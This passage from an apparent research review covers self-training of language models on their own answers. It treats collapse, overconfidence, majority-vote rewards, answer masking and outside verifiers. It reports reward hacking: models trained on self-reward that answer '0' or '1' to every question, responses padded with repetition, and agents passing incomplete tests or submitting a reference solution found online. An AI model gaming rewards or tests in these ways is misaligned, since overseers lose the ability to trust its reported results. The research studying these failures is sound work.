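The smaller effect came from truncated sampling. At each step, the program used top-$p$ sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least 95%. If one token has a probability of 0.96, it is always selected, so training keeps raising its probability and nothing lowers it. The share of steps with such a token rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, as truncation made the model sharper, which in turn led to more truncation.

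Changing these choices one at a time gave the following results:

| Training on the model's own answers | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over a random half, truncated sampling | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

Two passes over half the answers take as many steps as one pass over all of them, but entropy fell about twice as fast with two passes. The benefit of a single pass therefore doesn't come only from training less. The result for one pass with exact sampling closely matches the argument, but it comes from a single run.

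The model can change over repeated rounds even when the average push is zero. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that random errors accumulate because each round samples from the model that the last round produced. In the example with A and B, suppose drawing A moves A's probability from 0.70 to 0.73, and drawing B moves it to 0.63. A's average probability is still 0.70, but the average entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.606. The paper proves that expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update, which need not be true of a real network. The argument also applies when training pushes every sampled answer down instead of up, because reversing the sign leaves the average push at zero.

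*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) models each generation as samples drawn from the previous one. Without any outside data, the process settles on a single random outcome with probability one. If a generation has ten answers, seven A and three B, repeated random redrawing leads to all A 70% of the time and all B 30% of the time, typically after about a dozen generations. With more samples per generation, the process takes proportionally longer to settle. In a language model, five rounds may well be too few for sampling noise alone to matter much, which would be consistent with the flat entropy in the one-pass run.

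### What five rounds do to confidence

Sharper output would not harm a filter if confident answers stayed reliable. Sumit and colleagues tested this by giving the model 600 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and academic subjects before training and after five rounds. The standard loop, with two passes and truncated sampling, barely changed accuracy (57.3% to 56.7%) or the AUROC of confidence (0.711 to 0.704).

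Calibration is harder to compare because the original model was already extremely overconfident. Its average confidence was 96.3%, which left little room for an increase, and its ECE rose by only 0.015. The researchers therefore calibrated the original model first, dividing its logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a constant chosen using gold labels. When they applied the same constant after five rounds, the model's average confidence was 4.9 points above its accuracy.

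Accuracy on the most confident fifth of the questions fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or from about 104 right answers out of 120 to 96, while the AUROC hardly changed. This drop is more serious for self-training because a top-fraction filter would take its labels from these answers.

A developer can correct most of the general overconfidence without new labels. In each round, Sumit and colleagues chose a new constant to bring the model's average entropy on the test questions back to that of the calibrated original. For all but one of the variants they tried, this brought ECE within 0.010 of what they could achieve with gold labels. The correction would help keep a fixed threshold meaningful, but it does little about wrong answers that have moved to the top of the ranking. Training on each answer only once helped more with that problem. It kept average precision, which gives extra weight to the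 most confident answers, at 0.781, compared with 0.782 before training and 0.741 after the standard loop.

Another variant added a filter that kept the more confident half of the answers in each round. Confidence ended 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low after training on a random half. Accuracy was almost the same, at 56.2% with the filter and 56.4% without. One would expect this if selecting by confidence trains the model on its own sharpest answers. But the researchers ran the filtered version only once, with one selection rule, and they present it as a warning rather than a result. The experiment also covers just one small model, trained on trivia, where Song and colleagues found almost no gap for a filter to exploit.

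Overconfidence can also grow when the weights stay fixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter model and an eight-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions, then criticise and revise their answers over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise, and high-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round than in the first. Most tests used only prompting, and the fine-tuned versions had been trained once on a fixed dataset, so the results show the effects of repeated self-review rather than repeated self-training.

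The timing of calibration made a large difference. Huang, Li and colleagues got the lowest error by calibrating once, after the last round, although their abstract recommends calibrating in every round. Calibrating only at the start worked poorly, probably because each revision shifted the model's confidence again.

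## Long training that ends in confident wrong answers

Researchers use the word "collapse" for two different failures. In generational collapse, each model learns from text the previous model wrote, and rare content gradually disappears. Random sampling is enough to cause this, even without a reward. Reward-driven collapse can happen within a single training run. The model's answers agree more and more, so its self-reward rises while its accuracy falls.

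### Losing rare content over generations

The best-known work on generational collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). Sumit and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that the model's distribution narrows, rare content vanishes, and task performance eventually falls.

Random redrawing of the kind Borkar modelled is most likely to eliminate rare content. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents are about one topic, and each new model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 documents that replace the old ones. After 100 generations, the topic has disappeared permanently in about 80% of runs, even though its average share across all runs is still 1%.

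Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is model collapse inevitable?* (2024). According to Sumit and colleagues, they found that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing it, prevents collapse. The example suggests why. If every batch stays in the pool, the $t$-th batch makes up only $1/t$ of it and moves the topic's share by only about $1/t$ as much. With $p$ for the topic's share and $n$ for the batch size, the variances add up to at most

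$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots\right) \approx 0.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The topic's share then has a standard deviation of at most about a quarter of a percentage point, however many generations follow, compared with about three points after 100 generations with replacement. The ten original documents also never leave the pool.

One defence is to keep real answers in the training data, but unlabelled questions don't come with any. Sumit and colleagues tested a version of this defence by replacing half of the model's answers in each round with reference answers from the dataset. After five rounds, accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the 56.7% from ordinary self-training. The most confident answers stayed more reliable than they did without the reference answers, with an average precision of 0.784 compared with 0.741. But the model became underconfident,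 and with the calibration constant chosen at the start, its average confidence ended 19 points below its accuracy.

They also tested a loss function that excludes tokens the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Earlier work had found that this loss lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much generated data before it collapses. In their experiment, it kept average confidence within two points of accuracy and partly protected the most confident answers, with an average precision of 0.767. Neither defence made the model more accurate.

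### Filters that prevent collapse and filters that speed it up

Two theoretical results seem to disagree about whether a model can avoid collapse by selecting its own training data. According to Sumit and colleagues, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that filtering generated data by the model's internal confidence prevents collapse. Qiao and colleagues (2026) showed that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data are biased.

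The results seem to differ because they make different assumptions about how answers are selected. In Fu and colleagues' setting, the original model scores several candidate answers to each prompt. It stays fixed, so later models cannot change the scores. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and chance moves the current model from an even split to 55% and 45%. A fixed scorer that rates both answers equally does not push the model further toward the more common one. If the current model does the scoring, it may now prefer that answer, and the next round of training widens the gap.

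A fixed scorer can still be biased. If it keeps 60% of the examples with one answer and 50% of those with the other, the odds of the first answer grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and an even split becomes 86% to 14% after ten rounds. Random sampling with 1,000 examples per round would typically move the split by only about five points in that time. Selection protects diversity only if the selected data still represent the original distribution fairly well. Even then, a fixed scorer that favors a wrong answer will keep favoring it in later rounds.

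Sumit and colleagues filtered answers by the current model's own confidence scores. In their single run, the model kept 83% of its entropy per round, compared with 88% when it trained on a random half of the answers. This fits the idea that a scorer that changes along with the model is riskier than a fixed one.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

He and colleagues studied reward-driven collapse in long training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from gold labels. They measured average accuracy over 32 responses to each problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, majority voting matched and sometimes beat gold labels. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and the rewards matched those from gold labels less and less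 often.

Anyone who stopped the experiment early would have concluded that gold labels were unnecessary. A developer could not have detected the later decline from the reward, which rose both while the model improved and while it got worse.

Careful tuning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per question for five self-rewards. Under nearly every setting, the model eventually lost accuracy. Even when they combined the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They suggest that this may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem, but tests on one small model and one dataset are not enough to establish that.

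The five rewards failed in three ways:

| Self-reward | What happened in long training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Average log-probability per token | Responses filled with repetition |
| Low token entropy | Responses filled with repetition |

The last three failures come from known biases in the scores, which favor short responses or predictable filler. Suppose a response has ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, and the model adds 90 repetitive tokens, each with probability 0.99. The probability of the whole response falls from 0.35 to 0.14, but the average log-probability per token rises from −0.105 to −0.020.

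Self-certainty may be less stable than the table suggests. Rahman and colleagues found that it led to collapse in every combination of model and subject they tested. Even the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable with majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. The results may differ because He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward.

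### Small sets of questions

The number of different problems strongly affected whether training collapsed. He and colleagues trained the same model on majority-vote answers to between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

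Repeated training on the same question cannot be the cause, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Consistent with this, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

Small sets may also run out of training signal, which is compatible with the first explanation. With 32 problems, the voting reward quickly approached its maximum. Under GRPO, a question stops changing the model once all its sampled answers agree, so training may largely have ended before anything could go wrong.

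Training on a benchmark's own questions usually means training on a small set. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024. Such small training sets may explain why TTRL and similar methods report large gains without collapse. Those gains are therefore weak evidence about training on tens of thousands of questions.

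Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. With majority voting on DAPO-17k, almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were correct by step 200, but more than 80% stayed correct throughout for a model of the same size that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

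He et al. propose choosing models for reinforcement learning by how many training steps they take to collapse. They count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards match the gold rewards. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse, and those that lasted longer gained more on AIME 2024 from training with gold labels. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with gold labels. Their definition of collapse relies on gold rewards, although they describe the test as needing no gold labels. A developer without an answer key would need another way to identify when a model collapses.

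### One answer to every question

In the most extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every question. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, rewarding responses that matched the majority vote. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 it was answering 0 to every problem. In the two examples they print, one about the amount of sucrose in a solution and the other about a moment of inertia, the model reaches the correct result in its reasoning (68.4 grams in the sucrose problem) and then gives 0 as its final answer. All the sampled responses agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

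Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) documented a similar collapse in more detail in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling eight responses per problem. Each response could earn one point for agreeing with the majority and one for its answer format. During training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy on the sampled responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In the last 50 steps, the model answered 1 almost every time. That is the correct answer to about 2.4% of the problems, which explains the remaining accuracy.

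The majority-vote theorem cannot explain why all the answers became 1, because under the theorem the answer to each question converges to that question's original majority answer. Training on some questions must have changed the answers to others.

Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of how the final answer is chosen. Suppose that each possible answer $k$ has a bias $b_k$, a number that raises or lowers its probability on every question. With $G$ responses to a question, the GRPO update changes this bias in proportion to

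$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,a_i=k} A_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the answer in response $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. In the restaurant example, five of eight responses agreed on \$108, each with an advantage of $+0.77$, so the bias for 108 rises by 0.48 times the step size. This makes 108 slightly more likely on every other question as well. An answer that wins votes on many questions, as small whole numbers presumably do, receives many such increases, which help it win still more votes. Once the model gives that answer every time, all the advantages are zero and the model stops changing.

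The KL penalty does little to stop this. It adds up changes over all the tokens in a response, so changing one or two answer tokens raises it much less than changing hundreds of reasoning tokens. In Ye and colleagues' measurements, the answer tokens moved sharply away from the original model while the reasoning tokens changed much more slowly. In one collapsed response, the model correctly derived $-5/3$ as the solution to an algebra problem and then gave 1 as its answer.

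### Masking the answer

Ye and colleagues address this by leaving the answer tokens out of the update. The final answers still determine the reward, but training changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and formatting tokens. In the restaurant example, the five responses that agree on \$108 still earn a higher reward, so training makes their reasoning more likely, but it does not directly raise the probability of writing "108" at the end.

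The full method, called OM-GRPO, makes two further changes. It uses the vote share as the reward instead of a hard majority. It also shows the model pairs of its own solutions and asks for a short final answer, which then counts as an extra vote. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Gold labels |
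|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

For baselines that collapsed, the researchers used the checkpoint that scored best on a labelled validation set. A developer without labels could not have identified that checkpoint, so OM-GRPO's practical advantage is larger than the table shows.

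Masking seems to keep training stable. Without it, the smallest model's average fell by only one point, but the collapse returned. With partial masking, training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update. Accuracy declined slowly when they received half, and collapsed quickly when they received three quarters.

Using a larger model delayed the problem but did not prevent it. Over ten passes through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base trained with majority voting rose from 76.3% to 79.8% on the MATH validation set, then fell to 75.1%. With OM-GRPO, it reached 80.6% and finished at 80.3%.

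Masking also helped on a writing task that rewarded low entropy in the final answer. Without a mask, the model learned to answer nearly every prompt with three dots, which kept the entropy low. With the mask, its scores fell at first but later recovered.

Ye and colleagues present a proof that masking prevents this kind of collapse, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that a collapse in the reasoning would have to change many tokens and so incur a large KL penalty. A model could instead learn to write "so the result is 1" near the end of its reasoning, which changes only a few unmasked tokens. Ye and colleagues saw no sign that the reasoning was becoming uniform. Masking also doesn't correct the majority answer to a question when it is wrong, so the model can still learn reasoning that leads to that question's wrong answer.

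### Rewards from the model's own checks

He et al. tested self-verification as another way to avoid collapse. The model writes a solution, judges whether it is correct, and receives that verdict as its reward. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes search, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic.

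Both models did better with self-verification than with average log-probability as the reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate, apparently because the model had found wrong solutions that passed its own verification. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50% for the rest of the run. The share of puzzles solved kept rising.

This is promising, but He and colleagues compared self-verification with a reward that tends to fail through repetition, and did not compare it with majority voting on the same puzzles. The result also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-trained version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

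He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. But the model still does the checking, so a change in the model can change the result. A program that does the arithmetic avoids this problem. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case for self-verification, and a small model may be much worse at checking a long proof than at adding a few numbers.

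### A shared bias and the number of questions

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why training on more questions can cause collapse. In this theory, training sharpens the answer to each question separately, while every question contributes an update to any bias they all share.

The simplest version has $N$ questions with two possible answers, A and B. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of A on question $i$, so that zero means an even split, and write

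$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The number $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ affects every question. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect of $v$. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a particular number or for short answers.

Suppose training takes three samples per question and rewards those that match the majority. If A has probability $p$, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

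$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is positive when A is the more likely answer and negative when B is. It fades as the model becomes certain. With many questions, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term is each question's own sharpening. It slows down as $N$ grows because training visits each question less often. The shared term does not slow down, because every question contributes to it.

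If the model favours A on half the questions and favours B equally strongly on the other half, their pushes cancel and the shared term is zero. But this balance is unstable while the model is undecided. Suppose the log-odds are $+0.5$ on half the questions and $-0.5$ on the rest, which gives each favoured answer a probability of 62%. If a small chance bias adds 0.1 to the log-odds on every question, the questions where the model favours A push with a strength of 0.067, while the others push back with only 0.047, so the shared bias grows.

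The opposite happens once the model is confident. With the same bias but log-odds of $+2$ and $-2$, the questions that favour B reduce the bias more than the others increase it, so it shrinks. The change comes when the favoured answer has a probability of about 79%. Training therefore avoids collapse only if the model becomes confident on individual questions before the shared bias grows large enough to overturn their answers.

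More questions make the race longer. If every question starts with log-odds of size $a$, the bias grows in total by a factor of about $e^{\Lambda}$, where

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the strongest push a question can exert. The bias overturns answers when this growth makes up for its small initial size $\delta$, which gives a critical number of questions:

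$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the growth factors are:

| Questions | $\Lambda$ | Growth of a small shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 500 | 2.6 | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 170 times |
| 2,000 | 10.3 | 29,000 times |

(The largest factors are theoretical, because the formula stops applying once the answers change.)

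### Testing the theory

Ding first tested the theory by simulating the same simplified model with random sampling. The majority answer was initially right on 80% of questions. Above the critical number, every question ended with the same answer, the reward rose to 0.999, and accuracy fell to 50%. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the critical number was about 536. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 reduced it from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square relationship. When all questions started above the 79% limit, none changed its answer, even in runs ten times as long.

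These simulations show that the formula describes the model Ding derived it from. A harder test used small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, it trained on majority votes alone. In one set of runs, none of the six networks collapsed with 16 questions, but all six collapsed with 512 or more.

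Ding then removed the shared bias by changing the network's design. The new network processed the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, so any constant preference for one answer cancelled out. None of 168 such networks collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse, at least in a small network with two possible answers.

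The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured how strongly the questions influenced each other before training, used the results in the simulation, and predicted whether most runs would collapse in each of 154 conditions. The predictions were right 71% of the time, while always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. The predictions ranked the runs fairly well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.87, but they were poorly calibrated. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed. For one network the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

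One reason is that the network changes as it learns. Training on one question can protect others by making the model more confident in its existing answers to them, which takes those questions out of the undecided range sooner. In one network, this protective influence fell by more than four fifths during the first pass through the data, although the theory assumes that it stays constant.

Adding a bonus for using both answers equally often stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network had learned a rule that produced balanced answers but was unrelated to the task. A check for repeated answers would therefore miss some collapsed models.

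Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the link to the results of He and colleagues is still indirect. The theory matches their finding that small sets are safer, and explains why models that start out less certain tend to collapse sooner. The threshold between 128 and 512 questions is weaker support, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ in those runs and a suitable value could produce almost any threshold. One result may also conflict with the theory. According to the theory, sampling more responses per question should allow training on more questions without collapse, but He and colleagues found that 32 responses per question brought collapse sooner than 8. This is not a direct contradiction, because the theoretical result is about the number of questions and their finding is about the number of steps.

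The masking experiments fit the theory better. If the shared bias acts mainly through the final answer tokens, leaving those tokens out of the update should weaken the bias. A partial mask should then help only if it is strong enough, which is what Ye and colleagues found.

### Errors that cancel at first

Ding's theory suggests how a model can collapse despite evidence that errors in majority votes largely cancel at a single step. At the start, different questions push the shared bias in different directions, so the total is close to zero. A measurement at that point would find almost no common error, whether or not the model would later collapse.

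The initial bias can be very small. Ding estimated from the simulations that it is typically 0.02 in log-odds, which would move a probability from 62.2% to 62.7%. With 1,000 questions, the bias could in principle grow 170-fold, more than enough to overturn an initial preference of 0.5 in log-odds. Gold labels would resist this growth, because if B is the correct answer to a question, its gold label keeps pushing the model toward B even after the model starts to prefer A. A majority vote switches to A and then adds to the bias.

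The experiments also differ in length. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps. The Qwen collapses described above mostly took hundreds of steps, although some weaker models failed much sooner.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions, but in Ding's theory, a large supply of them also keeps the model undecided on most of them, which gives a shared bias more time to grow. Fresh questions may therefore be best for a short run but risky for a long one. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the gradient measurements throughout a run that ends in collapse and see whether the errors become aligned before accuracy starts to fall.

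## Adding labels or checks from outside

In the collapses described above, the model supplied both the answers and the evidence that they were right. A developer can avoid this by using information from outside the model. A program can check each answer, or a person can label the most doubtful questions. With a small set of labelled cases, the developer can also train a separate checker or measure how often a filter is wrong. These methods replace an assumption about the model's confidence, but they require money or computation and rely on other assumptions.

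### Programs and proof checkers

When a program checks the answers, self-training no longer has to assume that the model's confident answers are more likely to be correct. A wrong answer gets no reward, even if the model is 99% sure of it. He and colleagues give two examples. A program can test a proposed formula for an integral by evaluating it at a few points, and Lean, a proof-checking language, can confirm a proof within seconds. They argue that such checks stay equally reliable as the model improves, whereas the model's confidence changes with every update.

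A program can also use evidence that is missing from the model's input. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model judge, from records of AI agents repairing code, whether each repair had worked. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, because the outcome depended on tests whose results did not appear in the records.

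Programs that check answers need no gold label for each one, but someone has to write the tests or state the problem formally. These programs also cannot help if the model never produces a right answer, so self-training still relies on the assumption about coverage.

The larger difficulty is that tests can be incomplete. Suppose a model has to write a program that adds a tip to a restaurant bill, and all three tests use a 20% tip. A program that always adds 20% passes, and training rewards it as much as a correct one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes this error and its opposite, in which a correct program fails a faulty test. It treats deliberate exploitation as a special case of the first error, as when an agent finds the reference solution on the internet and submits it.

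The argument in He et al. therefore needs a qualification. A test suite gives the same result for the same program however capable the model becomes, but training changes which programs the model writes. If wrong programs that pass are easier to find than right ones, they become more common, and passing the tests becomes weaker evidence of correctness. It is much harder to get a wrong proof past a proof checker, but the checker covers only the formal statement. If software mistranslates a problem into Lean, a valid proof can leave the original problem unsolved.

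Many tasks have no such check. Yang and colleagues, in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where several outcomes may be acceptable.

### How good an imperfect check has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many errors a filter can let through. Their theorem covers a classifier with two labels and unlimited training data. Let $p$ be the share of generated labels that are wrong, and suppose the filter keeps a share $\phi$ of the right labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. Training succeeds completely if $p$ is below

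$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and above that point the classifier learns the exact opposite of the right labels. A filter that keeps 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.73, so the generator could be wrong almost three times in four.

The condition holds exactly when more than half of the kept labels are right. This is a lenient standard, and it depends on the wrong labels averaging out. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the theorem treats errors as independent noise, which ignores the structure of what a real model generates.

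Feng and colleagues also trained a Transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices (characteristic numbers that a program can calculate exactly). Its most probable answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of matrices. When the model generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the model could not reliably identify it, and picking the candidate it rated most probable succeeded for only 19.2%.

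A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, which had learned from only 200,000 examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model still beat the original when the checker accepted a random 54% or so of the wrong answers, which left only about a third of the training data correct. Under the two-label theorem, training should fail at that rate. Wrong answers may have done less harm here because the answers were eigenvalues, which can be wrong in many different ways.

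An outside checker is not always better than the model's own judgement. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues used a Llama-3 model to select summaries written by Llama-2 for training. Llama-3 was the better summariser, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Training on Llama-2's own selections improved on the original model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured articles that were easy to learn from.

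### Early gains that level off or reverse

Yi and colleagues studied what an imperfect checker does over many rounds. In their theory, a model estimates the coefficients $\theta^*$ of a linear equation, generates data from its current estimate $\hat\theta$, and retrains on the data that an outside verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ and accepts a data point $(x,y)$ if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

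where a smaller $r$ makes it stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise.

At first, filtering helps because it removes some random error from the model's estimate. But every round also pulls that estimate toward the verifier's, $\theta_c$. With enough accepted data in each round, the squared distance between the two is multiplied by at most a constant $\rho^2 < 1$ per round, so the model eventually learns $\theta_c$, including any mistake in it. A stricter verifier only makes this happen faster.

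For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 10.5, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and 10.5:

| Round | Estimate starting at 12 | Error | Estimate starting at 8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10.88 | 0.88 | 9.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10.69 | 0.69 | 10.19 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 0.50 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

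The model that starts at 12 improves and then levels off. The one that starts at 8 passes close to the truth and then gets worse. A model that started at 10.2 would end up further from the truth than it started.

Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with an image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier, a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the most realistic 10%. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real digits. The verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 digits, so much of the improvement still came from them. With verifiers trained on fewer digits, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

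Gains can also level off for other reasons. In another experiment, a small language model trained for 15 rounds on its own best news summaries, and its scores rose, then stabilised. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one, using the same measure as the final test, so a biased verifier probably did not cause the plateau.

### Gold labels for doubtful questions

If no program can check the answers, a developer can pay for gold labels on some of the questions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong labels cause collapse. They trained three Qwen3 base models on the DAPO-17k maths problems using majority votes as labels, then repeated the runs with every wrong vote masked, so that those questions had no effect on the update. The ordinary runs improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the masked runs stayed stable. This is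 strong evidence that errors which largely cancel in a single update can still ruin a long run. Masking the wrong votes required a gold label for every question, so it was useful for diagnosis but did not save labels.

Some wrong labels distort training more than others. Wang and colleagues measure the distortion by the distance between two lists of advantages for the same responses, one computed with the gold label ($A$) and one with the majority vote ($\tilde A$):

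$$s = \|A - \tilde A\|_2.$$

In the bad case of the restaurant bill, where two correct responses out of eight lose the vote to five that agree on $96, the distance is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. The distance would be 2.8 if all eight responses were wrong, because gold labels would then give no signal, and zero if the majority were right. A gold label is therefore most useful on a question where some of the model's responses are correct but a wrong answer wins the vote.

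Calculating the distance requires the gold label, so their method, CARE, predicts the distance instead. It uses two small classifiers, which take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and how the votes are spread. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates how many of the minority responses are right. CARE keeps the majority label on the questions that look most reliable, obtains gold labels for 20% of questions, and drops the rest. The new gold labels are also used to update the classifiers, which helps them stay accurate as the model changes.

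The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The random method uses gold labels for a random 20% of questions and majority votes for the rest.

| Model | Before training | Majority votes only | 20% gold labels, random | 20% gold labels, CARE | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
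| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Adding gold labels for randomly chosen questions brought almost no benefit, because the remaining wrong majority votes still harmed training. Training on those gold labels alone worked better than also using majority votes for the other questions. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from dropping questions (55% of each batch for the two larger models and 70% for the smallest).

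CARE uses an estimate learned from gold labels instead of assuming that high agreement means a right answer. It still relies on those estimates holding for unlabelled questions, and it needs someone to answer questions throughout training. A 20% budget allows roughly 7,000 requests for answers over two passes through about 17,400 problems. Wang and colleagues chose by hand what share of majority labels to keep, and ran tests only on maths and logic puzzles.

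### A classifier trained on 200 labels

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, obtained all their labels in advance. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answer 200 labelled maths problems, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a second copy of the model to predict the mark. The original model then answered 100,000 unlabelled problems. The classifier labelled about 35,000 of the answers as right, and the researchers kept the 2,911 for which its prediction had the lowest entropy. They then fine-tuned the original model on these answers and the 200 labelled problems.

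They repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which wrote short programs for answering questions about images:

| Training data | Maths problems | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.2% | 52.2% |
| 200 labels | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| 200 labels and all the model's own answers | 25.6% | 52.0% |
| 200 labels and answers the classifier accepted | 27.4% | 53.6% |
| 200 labels and the most confident accepted answers | 30.1% | 54.1% |
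| 3,000 labels (maths) or 2,000 (images) | 30.6% | 54.5% |

Unfiltered answers did not help, but the classifier and the confidence filter both did. The maths test had only 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and the 0.5-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

The researchers used a further 500 labelled maths problems and 891 labelled image questions to decide when to stop training and how strictly to filter. If the comparison runs used the same validation sets, counting these labels reduces the saving from fifteenfold to about fivefold in maths, and to less than threefold for images.

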